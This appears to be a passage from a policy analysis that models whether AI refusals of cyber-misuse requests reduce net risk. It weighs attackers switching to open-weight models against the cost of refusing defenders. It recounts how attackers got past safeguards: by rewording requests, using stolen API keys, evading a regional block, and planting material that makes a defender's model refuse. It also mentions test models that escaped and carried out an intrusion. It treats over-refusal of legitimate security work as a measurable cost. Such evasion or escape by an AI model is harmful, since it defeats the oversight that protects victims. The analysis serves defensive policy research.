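Suppose a criminal group would break into ten companies with the frontier model's help, seven with an open-weight model and four without AI. If the frontier model refuses and the group switches to the open-weight model, the refusal removes (10 − 7) / (10 − 4), or half, of the harm added by AI, but prevents only 30% of the break-ins.

If attackers and defenders needed the same task done and had the same alternatives, the removed harm share would be one minus the recovered value share. A refusal that leaves a tester with 40% of the help on exploits would also leave a criminal with 40%, removing the other 60%. Critics therefore can't argue both that refusals cripple defenders because open-weight models are weak and that attackers lose nothing by switching to those models for the same work, unless they can explain why attackers have better alternatives.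 Some good reasons are that an attacker can lie, use somebody else's account or choose an easier victim, and can usually wait a week, which an incident responder can't.

### Giving up, slowing down or carrying on

After a refusal, an attacker may give up on AI help, continue with a weaker tool or a delay, or continue unaffected. The removed harm share is 100% for the attacker who gives up and works by hand, zero for the one who continues unaffected, and somewhere between for the one who is slowed down. (It can exceed 100% if the attacker abandons the attack altogether, because the refusal then also prevents harm that needed no AI.) If attackers responsible for a fraction $a$ of the AI-assisted harm give up, and those responsible for a fraction $b$ continue but lose a share $\ell$ of their harm, then

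$$\mu = a + b\,\ell$$

With $a$ = 20%, $b$ = 50% and $\ell$ = 40%, the share is 40%.

The estimate has to weight these fractions by the harm each attacker would otherwise do. Suppose refusals prevent 80% of the harm from 90 novices who would each do one unit, and 5% of the harm from ten skilled groups who would each do 50 units. The average reduction per attacker is about 73%, but total harm falls by only 16%.

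A novice has few skills and may not know how to run a local model, so they could plausibly give up after a refusal. Criminal groups can work without AI, but they care about time and cost because they need to make a profit. State teams have staff, money and patience, and may already run their own models.

A delay also costs these attackers different amounts. If harm is proportional to the number of targets still open, and half of them close every $T$ days, a delay of $t$ days removes

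$$1 - 2^{-t/T}$$

A criminal racing to use a newly published flaw might face a half-life $T$ of 14 days, in which case a five-day delay would remove 22% of the harm. For a spy whose targets have a half-life of two years, the same delay would remove about 0.5%.

Real attackers are getting harder to sort into types. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. A study should therefore classify attackers by what they could do before they had AI, when that information is available.

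### Which models attackers used

All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved Fable or Mythos. This may be evidence that the stricter safeguards on the newer models work, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered. Some of the misuse recorded on Opus could have started as requests to Fable that its filters transferred to Opus. Attackers who expected Fable to refuse may also have gone straight to Opus, which would be displacement from one Anthropic model to another.

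Many attackers use several models, and in October 2025 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common among the groups it banned. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the people behind one cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to prepare phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had already disrupted an actor that Anthropic later reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Such groups can probably take a refused request to another model as quickly as a well-equipped defender can.

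Attackers with good local alternatives still seek out American models. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes Chinese operators who evaded OpenAI's regional block to write propaganda with ChatGPT. OpenAI had earlier found that Chinese influence operations emphasised locally run Chinese models, and it could not determine why these operators chose ChatGPT. They may have found it better or just more convenient. Either way, they apparently gained something from it that a refusal could take away.

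Attackers' accounts of which model they use are not always reliable. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. Anthropic found a reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude but were getting a different model. A researcher who counted models from criminal advertisements would get both cases wrong.

### What happened after a refusal or a ban

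These cases come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Several concern surveillance, propaganda or biology, because some of the best-documented refusals are outside cybersecurity. The two biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Those two cases show how determined users respond to safeguards, which may differ from how criminals respond.

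| Case | What the provider did | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu researcher | Blocked high-risk work on its stronger models | The researcher spent weeks on the weakest ones | Weaker tool |
| AI service for life scientists | Refused requests, then banned the operator | The service sent such requests to a rival's model, and the operator returned within days | Continued; loss unknown |
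| Campaign against a Japanese politician | Refused to help plan it | The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT | Continued, apparently unaffected |
| Iranian surveillance malware | Refused nine in ten openly malicious requests | The developer built the malware with Claude anyway | Continued; loss unknown |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Banned the developer | The finished system kept running on local models | Deployment unaffected |
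| Criminal seeking an unreleased Claude model | Kept the model out of reach | The criminal kept attacking with models already available | Weaker tool |

The Iranian case shows why a refusal rate can't be used as an estimate of the share of harm removed. The safeguards stopped 90% of the direct requests, but the developer got what they needed from other requests. We don't know how much the refusals slowed the work, so the share of harm removed could be substantial or close to zero.

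OpenAI's case is the clearest example of an attacker continuing after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but by the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal may not have reduced the campaign's harm, which was small anyway. OpenAI found that the YouTube videos had single-digit views and that the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which may have limited it far more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

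The safeguards had a more visible effect in the bird flu case. Anthropic judged that the researcher received mainly clerical help and much less assistance than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its estimate is consistent with the known weakness of those older models in expert biology.

A refusal can also change what an attacker produces. A Russian-speaking propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for claims from anonymous sources. In a Chinese case, by contrast, Claude refused to produce a surveillance report but later gave the same user guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Coding both users as "continued" would hide this difference, which could matter a great deal to the people named.

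Bans need a separate column from refusals, because an attacker can evade one without evading the other. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen keys made bans less useful, since banning an account would have cut off its legitimate owner, but the requests still had to pass the model's safeguards. The life scientists' service shows that a banned operator can return in days. A few such cases aren't enough to estimate a return rate, because there are no further reports about banned attackers who never come back.

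### The attackers a provider can't see

A provider's threat report covers only the attackers the provider caught on its own service, so it can reveal little about the effect of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 attackers who would each do equal harm.

| After the refusal | If refusals work well | If refusals work badly |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 700 | 100 |
| Move to a local model | 200 | 800 |
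| Keep trying on the same service | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the provider | 20 | 20 |

The provider would publish the same 20 cases in both worlds, all about attackers who persisted, but the share of harm removed is at least 70% in one world and could be little more than 10% in the other.

More cases of this kind would not fix the problem. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail on each, which probably favours attackers who used Claude heavily. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. In August 2025, Anthropic called its safety measures "generally effective",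 but checking that would require knowing how many attackers stopped and how many went elsewhere.

Two providers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing their lists of attack groups, as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If one provider identifies 60 groups, another identifies 40, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, of which the two have found 88. This assumes that being caught by one provider doesn't change a group's chance of being caught by the other. But providers share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender. The estimate also excludes groups that use only local models, because they can't appear on either list.

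A better starting point would be a sample of attacks on victims, whatever model the attackers used. Google's analysts found a previously unknown flaw that criminals planned to exploit on a large scale, and features of the code convinced them that an AI model had helped. They don't believe it was Gemini, but they did not identify the model. Security companies could record such cases, including those where the model is unknown, and then ask providers to check their logs. Evidence from victims sometimes matches evidence from providers. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking spy using Claude, and notes that Microsoft had published a report in July on an attack method the spy used. Even a complete match would show only which model the attacker used, not whether another model had refused first.

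### Is control of access futile?

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that all attempts to control access to AI cyber capabilities are futile, including refusals, export controls, restricted releases and even a pause in AI research. Most controls apply in only one country, and most don't reach models that people run themselves. Schneier puts the American technical lead at a few months. He adds that a smaller model with better software around it can match a frontier model, as the Czech company Aisle showed by reproducing Mythos's vulnerability findings. Meanwhile, refusals deprive defenders of the best tools. Schneier concludes that policy should direct the best AI to defence, and that the US government should make clear it won't ban models with strong cyber capabilities.

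Much of this holds up, including the gap of a few months. But Aisle's result concerns finding flaws, and open-weight models do less well at turning flaws into attacks. "Futile" also implies that attackers lose nothing by switching. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal probably wouldn't have made that effort if a free download were just as good. Every attempt to reach the model failed, so access control worked for that model in this case.

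The technology company WWT takes a more moderate position in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, accepting that misuse is a real risk but arguing that blanket refusals stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense." Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, where refusals hindered the responders but not the attacker. That attacker was OpenAI's own escaped test models, so the incident is no evidence of which models criminals choose. Anthropic's cases show that many serious attackers do use hosted models with safeguards. These cases also support a better version of WWT's argument, because the safeguards often failed to stop those attackers.

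The usual reply to Schneier is that delaying attackers, raising their costs and detecting them are useful even when substitutes exist. The documented delays are short, from a few days after a ban to about two weeks in the Takaichi case, where the refusal may not have caused any of the wait. A few days can help when criminals are trying to exploit a flaw before defenders patch it, provided the defenders use the time, but they help very little against a patient spy.

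Evidence on whether cost deters attackers is mixed. Attackers have to maintain accounts, hide their locations and replace what they lose, and the expense should discourage a novice more than a state. But attackers can share the expense by pooling accounts, and when they use a stolen key, its owner pays. Keeping attackers out therefore shifts some of the cost to other victims, so an estimate of the harm prevented should subtract the harm from any theft that would not have happened otherwise.

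The chance to detect attackers is a good reason to have them on a hosted service, but not necessarily to refuse them. A blocked request led Anthropic to investigate the life scientists' service. However, a provider can monitor a conversation without refusing anything, and it can no longer monitor an attacker who moves to a local model because of a refusal. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after a refusal, and OpenAI learned this only because the refused user came back. An estimate of the benefit of refusals should therefore count the investigations that start with a block and subtract those that become impossible because the attacker left. Refusals can also help attackers directly. WWT reports that attackers can plant material that makes a defender's model refuse to analyse it.

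Once an open-weight model can do a task as well as the refusing model, refusing that task prevents almost no harm from anyone able to use the open one. If closed models keep improving at the same pace, new tasks will appear that only they can do. The share of harm removed by refusing any one task could then fall towards zero within months, while the share for whichever tasks are hardest at the time stays roughly the same.

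### What range the evidence supports

| Attacker | Why the share could be high | Why it could be low | What the cases establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Depends on AI; may give up | Criminal services and downloads need less skill each year | Almost nothing, since novices who give up are invisible |
| Criminal group | Delay and cost reduce profit | Can steal access and choose other victims | Some continue with the models they can reach |
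| State team | May want abilities that only the newest models have | Has skills, patience and local models | Some continue after a refusal, with little visible delay |

The evidence doesn't support a numerical range for any of these types. The cases show that refusals don't always stop attackers, and the bird flu researcher suggests that safeguards can reduce the help a determined user gets. The share is probably highest for novices and lowest for state teams doing work that open models already handle, but this is a judgement about their alternatives rather than a measurement.

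If an attacker were certain to switch to GLM-5.2 after a refusal, and harm were proportional to this summer's exploit test scores, the refusal would remove 44% of the AI-assisted harm compared with getting help from Opus 4.8, and 63% compared with Mythos Preview. Attackers might also give up, which would raise the figure, or reword the request and get the original model's help, which would lower it. Anyone estimating net risk should therefore try values from 0 to 100% for the share of harm removed, for each type of attacker, and report the break-even point rather than pick a middle value and treat it as evidence.

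## Estimating the net risk effect of a refusal policy

A refusal policy lowers risk overall if it prevents more harm by attackers than it causes by depriving defenders of help. The removed harm share and the recovered value share are only fractions, so to compare the two sides, a researcher also needs to know how many attackers and defenders ask, how often the model refuses each group, and how much is at stake each time.

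### Why grading single responses can't settle it

Most tests of refusals grade one response at a time. Saebo and colleagues' CyberDualEval benchmark gives each model a safe utility score, the fraction of safe tasks it completes, and a threat score, the fraction of risky tasks it completes. When requests rated 1 or 2 count as safe, three open-weight models score highest on both, with 62–68% for safe utility and 59–64% for threat. Five closed models refused every risky request, so their threat scores are zero.

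A criminal refused by one of the five closed models can take the task to an open-weight model that succeeds about 60% of the time, and the benchmark doesn't measure this switching. It also gives every safe task equal weight. The five closed models refused every request for a proof of concept, including 157 of the 587 safe requests, and a tester might value a proof of concept far more than an answer to an analysis question.

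Combining the grades into one score doesn't help. Suppose that in a million security sessions, a model refuses 10% of the 990,000 legitimate ones and 60% of the 10,000 malicious ones.

| Measure | Refuse nothing | Refuse 10% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all sessions | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| Correct responses, average of the two groups | 50% | 75% |
| Refusals that hit legitimate users | – | 94% |

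The first measure favours refusing nothing and the second favours the policy. Even the 94% isn't a decisive argument against refusals, because all these figures would be the same whether every refused attacker gave up or got equally good help elsewhere within a minute. The policy would prevent a great deal of harm if the attackers gave up, but none if they got that help.

Linder and colleagues come closer to what is needed. They judge a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage it could do, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. A provider could use these criteria to decide which requests to refuse, but would still have to estimate what the refused users do next.

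### The estimate, term by term

Let $N_L$ and $N_M$ be the numbers of legitimate and malicious sessions, and $r_L$ and $r_M$ the fractions the model refuses. Its help is worth $v$ to a defender and adds $h$ to the harm an attacker does. With $\rho$ for the recovered value share, $\mu$ for the removed harm share and $W$ for any wider effects of moving users to other models, the net risk effect of refusing, compared with refusing nothing, is

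$$\Delta R = N_L\, r_L\, v\,(1-\rho) + W - N_M\, r_M\, h\,\mu$$

A negative result means that the policy lowers risk.

In the million sessions above, suppose help is worth 5 units to a defender, who recovers 80% of it elsewhere, and adds 100 units of harm to a malicious session. The policy refuses 99,000 legitimate sessions, and each loses one unit, so the cost is 99,000. It also refuses 6,000 malicious sessions, which would prevent 600,000 units of harm if no attacker found a substitute. The actual benefit is 600,000 times the removed harm share. Leaving $W$ out for now, the policy breaks even when

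$$\mu^* = \frac{N_L\, r_L\, v\,(1-\rho)}{N_M\, r_M\, h} = \frac{99{,}000}{600{,}000} = 16.5\%$$

Changing a single input can move that figure a long way.

| Harm per malicious session | Value defenders recover | Cost | Greatest possible benefit | Break-even removed harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 99,000 | 600,000 | 16.5% |
| 100 | 40% | 297,000 | 600,000 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 99,000 | 6,000,000 | 1.65% |

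The break-even figure is useful because nobody has measured what share of attackers' AI-assisted harm refusals remove. A reader who thinks the share is about a quarter should support the policy in the first row and oppose it in the second. Cisco Talos writes that the adversary "pays none of this penalty", which amounts to setting the share at zero. If that were true, every refusal of a defender would raise risk, but Cisco Talos offers no measurement of the share.

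Both sides of the comparison must use the same units. If the result is to describe risk, the 5 units must be harm that the defender's work prevents, such as breaches avoided. Saving an analyst an afternoon also has value, but an estimate that includes it measures benefits and harms in general, and a policy could then fail the test without making anyone less secure. Both figures must also exclude whatever the user could have done without AI, because the two shares are fractions of the help the model adds.

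### What the averages hide

The example treats all refused defenders as alike. Suppose instead that 90,000 of the 99,000 refused legitimate sessions are routine work, worth 1 unit each with 84% recovered elsewhere. The other 9,000 are penetration tests worth 45 units each, with 40% recovered. The average value is still 5 and the average recovery is still 80%, but the cost is now

$$90{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.16 + 9{,}000 \times 45 \times 0.60 = 257{,}400$$

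In this example, break-even rises from 16.5% to 42.9% because the most valuable help is also the hardest to replace. Multiplying two averages ignores this correlation, which seems likely to hold for exploit development. A researcher should calculate the loss for each type of task, and the benefit for each type of attacker, before adding them up.

A policy can also look better on average than its strictest part does. Suppose a more lenient filter would refuse 2% of legitimate sessions and 50% of malicious ones, and that refusals remove 40% of the harm.

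| Policy | Cost to defenders | Harm prevented | Net reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient filter | 19,800 | 200,000 | 180,200 |
| Strict filter | 99,000 | 240,000 | 141,000 |

The strict filter is better than no filter but worse than the lenient one. Moving from lenient to strict takes another 79,200 units from defenders and could prevent at most 100,000 more units of harm, so tightening reduces net risk only if the removed harm share exceeds 79.2%. A provider that wants to defend a wide safety margin therefore has to compare it with a narrower one, not just show that its safeguards as a whole do more good than harm.

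### Rare, very large harms

An average of 100 units of harm per malicious session could mean that every session does about 100, or that 9,999 sessions do 10 each and one does about 900,000. In the second case, the amount of harm prevented depends almost entirely on whether the refusal stops that one attacker. If refusals remove half of the ordinary attackers' harm and none of the exceptional attacker's, they remove 5% of the total, well below break-even. If they remove half of the exceptional attacker's harm and none of the ordinary attackers', they remove 45%.

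Sampling makes this worse. A provider that examined 1,000 of the 10,000 malicious sessions would have a 90% chance of missing the exceptional one. It would estimate the harm at 10 units per session and break-even at 165%, and the policy would look hopeless. If the sample included that session, the estimated harm would be about 910 units per session, break-even would be under 2%, and the policy would look obviously right.

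In expert forecasts of damage from computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, a very unlikely outcome can add more to the expected damage than a much likelier one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) asked experts how likely data-damaging worms were to cause different amounts of damage in 2026, assuming no further improvement in AI. The median expert gave a 20% probability to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% probability to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range, the smaller outcome adds about $63 million to the expected damage. The larger one is roughly 200 times less likely but adds about $3 billion, nearly 50 times as much.

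Halstead and Righetti found the totals from these answers implausible because they were about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. But that average rests on only two attacks since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, too few to distinguish a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar worm from a 0.01% chance.

Refusing a defender can also lead to a catastrophe. Suppose one of the 99,000 refused legitimate sessions would have found the flaw behind a breach costing a million units. With 80% recovery, the expected loss rises by 200,000 units and break-even rises from 16.5% to 49.8%. Including rare disasters only on the attackers' side therefore largely determines the result in advance.

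### Wider effects of moving users

The term $W$ covers harm to people outside the refused session. Estimates of $W$ are easy to inflate because nobody can check them, so it is better to calculate the result without $W$ first and then work out how large $W$ would have to be to reverse it.

With a removed harm share of 40%, the strict filter has a net benefit of 141,000 units. If refusals move 10% of the refused legitimate sessions to open-weight models, the same rate as in the invented example of 1,000 sessions, then 9,900 sessions move. Each would have to cause more than 14 units of wider harm to reverse the result, nearly three times the value of the help to the defender.

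Refusals could increase risk if the defenders who are refused help less safeguarded models to grow. Their use would have to bring the developer money or data, which would have to produce a better model, which would then have to help attackers more than defenders. Each step is doubtful. The 9,900 sessions are 1% of security work on one model, and open-weight models were gaining users quickly for other reasons, including price. A user who downloads the weights can run the model without paying the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of open models generally don't see their users' feedback and interaction logs either. A developer that also sells access to its own hosted copy does get revenue and may get data, so the effect may not be zero.

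Lost monitoring, which *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) discusses in connection with terrorist misuse of AI, is a more serious concern. It does little harm when a penetration tester leaves but can matter a lot when an attacker does, in which case it should be counted in the removed harm share. Suppose an attacker would do 100 units of harm if the model did not refuse, 70 with an open-weight model and none without AI. Refusing seems to prevent 30 units. If the provider's monitoring would have prevented 10 of the 100 anyway, refusing prevents only 20, and the removed harm share is 20/90, or 22%, instead of 30%.

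A provider that drives incident responders away may also lose feedback. It will have fewer examples of harmless forensic work for correcting its filters, and might keep refusing such work for longer. The loss is probably small, because the provider normally sees the requests it refused and angry customers may well tell it what went wrong. But it should check whether its filters improve more slowly for the kinds of work that customers have stopped sending.

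Some wider effects of displacement are beneficial. A team that moved to a local model after a refusal has a tested alternative ready when a hosted model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June. A list of wider effects that includes only harms or only benefits is probably incomplete.

### Marginal-risk frameworks

Researchers who study the release of open-weight models already have a method for dealing with substitutes. They estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

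1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own example from early 2024, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because similar tools had existed for years and partly because they knew of no successful malicious use. The steps still work, but that conclusion is out of date because open-weight models can now turn published security fixes into working exploits.

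For a refusal policy, the same comparison in reverse gives the share of harm removed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of release against the marginal risk. The net risk formula does this through the defenders' term, but it requires a common unit for benefits and risk.

Marginal estimates can miss harm when two models can replace each other. Suppose an attacker would do 100 units of harm with either a closed model or an open one, and none without AI. If the closed model refuses, the attacker uses the open one, so the refusal prevents no harm. If the open model had never been released, the attacker would have used an unguarded closed model, so the open model's release added no harm. Each developer can correctly say that its choice makes no difference, although the two choices together account for all 100 units.

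Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk in their safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

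Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards accurately, because much of the information is secret. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each looks acceptable. If five companies in turn each accept a 4% increase over the existing level, total risk rises by about 22%. Two models with different strengths may also cause more harm together than either could alone. In that case, one company's refusal still reduces risk, even when the other model is just as good overall.

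The choice of baseline affects how visible this drift is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical standards from marginal assessments. A provider deciding what to refuse today needs a marginal assessment, because attackers will use today's alternatives. Repeating the calculation against a fixed date would show whether total risk has been rising while each decision looked harmless. The estimate also needs regular updating. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticises most current evaluations for not systematically comparing models with what is already available, and recommends explicit triggers for new comparisons. For a refusal policy, an obvious trigger is the release of a stronger open-weight model, which could reduce both the harm refusals do to defenders and the benefit of refusing attackers.

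### Quantitative models of AI-assisted harm

Several recent risk models could supply the harm figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much safeguards reduce large-scale harm by novices. Halstead and Righetti modeled worms that damage data.

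| Model | What it multiplies | Where the inputs come from | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage | Incident data, nine experts, experts simulated by Claude | Attackers with no useful AI |
| Clymer and colleagues | Attempts, chance of success for the time spent, damage | Expert estimates, tests by people paid to evade the safeguards | No AI assistant |
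| Halstead and Righetti | Capability, willingness, damage | Past worms, surveys of 17–21 people | No further improvement in AI |

None of the three includes an attacker who is refused and moves to another model. Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open model. A researcher could still run their method three times, for attackers with the refusing model, with the best alternative and without AI.

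| Invented ransomware example | No AI | Alternative model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Annual damage at $1 million per success | $50.0 million | $80.9 million | $105.6 million |

If every refused group uses the alternative, the removed harm share is (105.6 − 80.9) / (105.6 − 50.0), or about 44%. The two AI models differ only slightly in each row, but the differences multiply.

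Estimating the inputs takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single type of ransomware attack, each expert considered up to 50 combinations of a risk factor and an AI ability level. For each combination, they gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The researchers then drew thousands of possible values from the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns uncertainty about the inputs into a range for the total. They linked the inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how probabilities depend on each other. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also use Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

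In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. It appeared to lower the damage from espionage and from ransomware against large companies, but part of that reduction arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. Human experts also assessed one scenario, and their estimates of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the models they studied are now far behind current models.

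Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a cost in time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model has a 30% chance of success after 20 days, and would need ten more days to get past the safeguards. With the safeguards on, the 30% chance arrives on day 30, and anyone who gives up after 25 days never reaches it. The researchers combine these delays with an estimate of how long novices are prepared to keep trying. (Their printed formula for risk without an assistant uses the success rate with an unprotected one. This looks like a slip, because it would make safeguarded AI appear to reduce risk.)

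Their attackers respond to safeguards only by spending more time evading them. If an open-weight model would give the novice the same 30% chance by day 24, the safeguards cost four days instead of ten, and the person who gives up after 25 days gets there after all. To include displacement, a researcher should use whichever route gives the higher chance of success at each point in time:

$$p_{\text{after refusal}}(t) = \max\{\,p_{\text{evade}}(t),\; p_{\text{switch}}(t)\,\}$$

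Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters to imagine an AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop exploits powerful enough for a major worm. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that keeping the model closed, with refusals and other safeguards, would mean a lower risk of a $10 billion worm than releasing its weights without safeguards. Respondents disagreed widely about how much lower, and generally expected the safeguards to affect less skilled attackers most.

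In principle these answers are net estimates, because the closed model would also refuse defenders. But they compare releasing a model openly with keeping it closed. When a provider is deciding whether to refuse, somebody else's open-weight model is usually already available, so the refusal would take less away from users.

Their analysis also shows why the estimate needs a stated period. They expect better AI exploit development to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. Defenders could start to benefit after six to twelve months, as companies release software that AI has already checked for flaws. Refusing might therefore reduce net risk over three months but not over two years.

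One objection to these models is that their inputs are not independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post in which the SaferAI researchers behind the nine cyber models explain their method, pointed out that attacks multiply when they become profitable and that defenders spend more when they lose too much. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. The researchers conceded that independence was a limiting assumption, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from.

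The net risk formula has the same weakness because it assumes the same people would use the model under either policy. Suppose dropping refusals would attract 5,000 more malicious sessions from weaker models and 50,000 more legitimate ones from users who had stopped asking. If these users resemble the refused ones, the loss from refusing rises to 149,000, the greatest possible benefit rises to 1.1 million, and break-even falls from 16.5% to 13.5%. Neither group would appear in the provider's refusal log.

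### How double counting arises

The most common mistake is probably to treat every refused session as a separate attack. If a criminal rewords one request until the model has refused five sessions, the potential harm is still that of one operation. At that rate, the 6,000 refused malicious sessions would represent 1,200 operations, and break-even would rise from 16.5% to 82.5%. Defenders also reword requests, and if each legitimate task accounts for two refused sessions, the estimated harm from refusing legitimate work halves and break-even falls to about 41%. Counting tasks and operations instead of sessions avoids the problem, although a provider may find it hard to tell which sessions belong together.

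A single breach can be counted twice. Suppose a refused tester misses a flaw and a criminal, also refused, then exploits it. The breach could count both as a result of the tester's lost help and as harm the criminal did despite being refused. Counting it in both places makes the policy look riskier than it is. The solution is to hold defences constant when estimating the attackers' term and to put all the effects of weaker defence in the defenders' term.

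Lost monitoring is also counted twice if a researcher subtracts it from the removed harm share and then adds it to $W$. An estimate of defenders' value double-counts if it includes both the hours AI saves and the breaches those hours would have prevented. Murray and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their attack models. They sometimes left out "defense evasion" as a separate step because the chance of completing other steps already depended on avoiding detection.

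### Ranges and the inputs that matter most

Since the break-even formula only multiplies and divides, doubling the harm per session has exactly the same effect as halving the legitimate refusal rate. The input that drives the answer is therefore the one whose plausible values span the largest ratio. If each input is right to within a factor $f_i$, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the result is right to within a factor of

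$$F = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln f_i)^2}$$

For the example, the ranges might look like this.

| Input | Middle estimate | Right to within a factor of | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per malicious session | 100 | 10 | 54% |
| Number of malicious sessions | 10,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Value of help to a defender | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| Share of value not recovered | 20% | 2 | 5% |
| Legitimate refusal rate | 10% | 1.5 | 2% |
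| Malicious refusal rate | 60% | 1.3 | 1% |

Together these give a factor of about 23, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 0.7% to nearly 380%. A figure above 100% means the policy would fail even if every refused attacker went back to working without AI. Refusal rates are the easiest of these inputs to measure, but they contribute least to the uncertainty. Measuring both perfectly would only reduce the factor from 23 to 22, while estimating the harm per session to within a factor of 3 would reduce it to 11.

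Real estimates may rank the factors differently. In the study by Murray and colleagues, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, which fits the invented ranges. But across the study's nine models, all the main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. Researchers should therefore calculate each factor's share of the uncertainty for each case.

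Minimising expected harm also requires the average rather than the middle estimate. If harm per session follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 10 of that median, its average is about 266, because the largest values pull it up. The same calculation for the value of help gives an average of about 6.2, compared with a middle estimate of 5. Using both averages lowers break-even from 16.5% to under 8%.

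With ranges this wide, a published estimate is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks a malicious session does 20 units of harm instead of 100 can put that number into the formula, see that break-even rises to 82.5%, and then debate the evidence for each number. The SaferAI researchers draw a parallel with the first probabilistic study of American nuclear reactors, published in 1975. Regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979, but critics could correct specific assumptions because the study had stated them explicitly. It had also identified seemingly minor events as a major source of risk before the accident at Three Mile Island.

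## Comparing refusal with verified access and other policies

A provider can refuse risky requests from everyone, pass them to an older model, answer or refuse each one based on its content, relax the limits for verified users, or answer everyone and monitor for misuse. Each policy changes different terms in the net risk formula, so each needs different measurements afterwards.

| Policy | What it changes in the estimate | What to measure after adopting it |
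|---|---|---|
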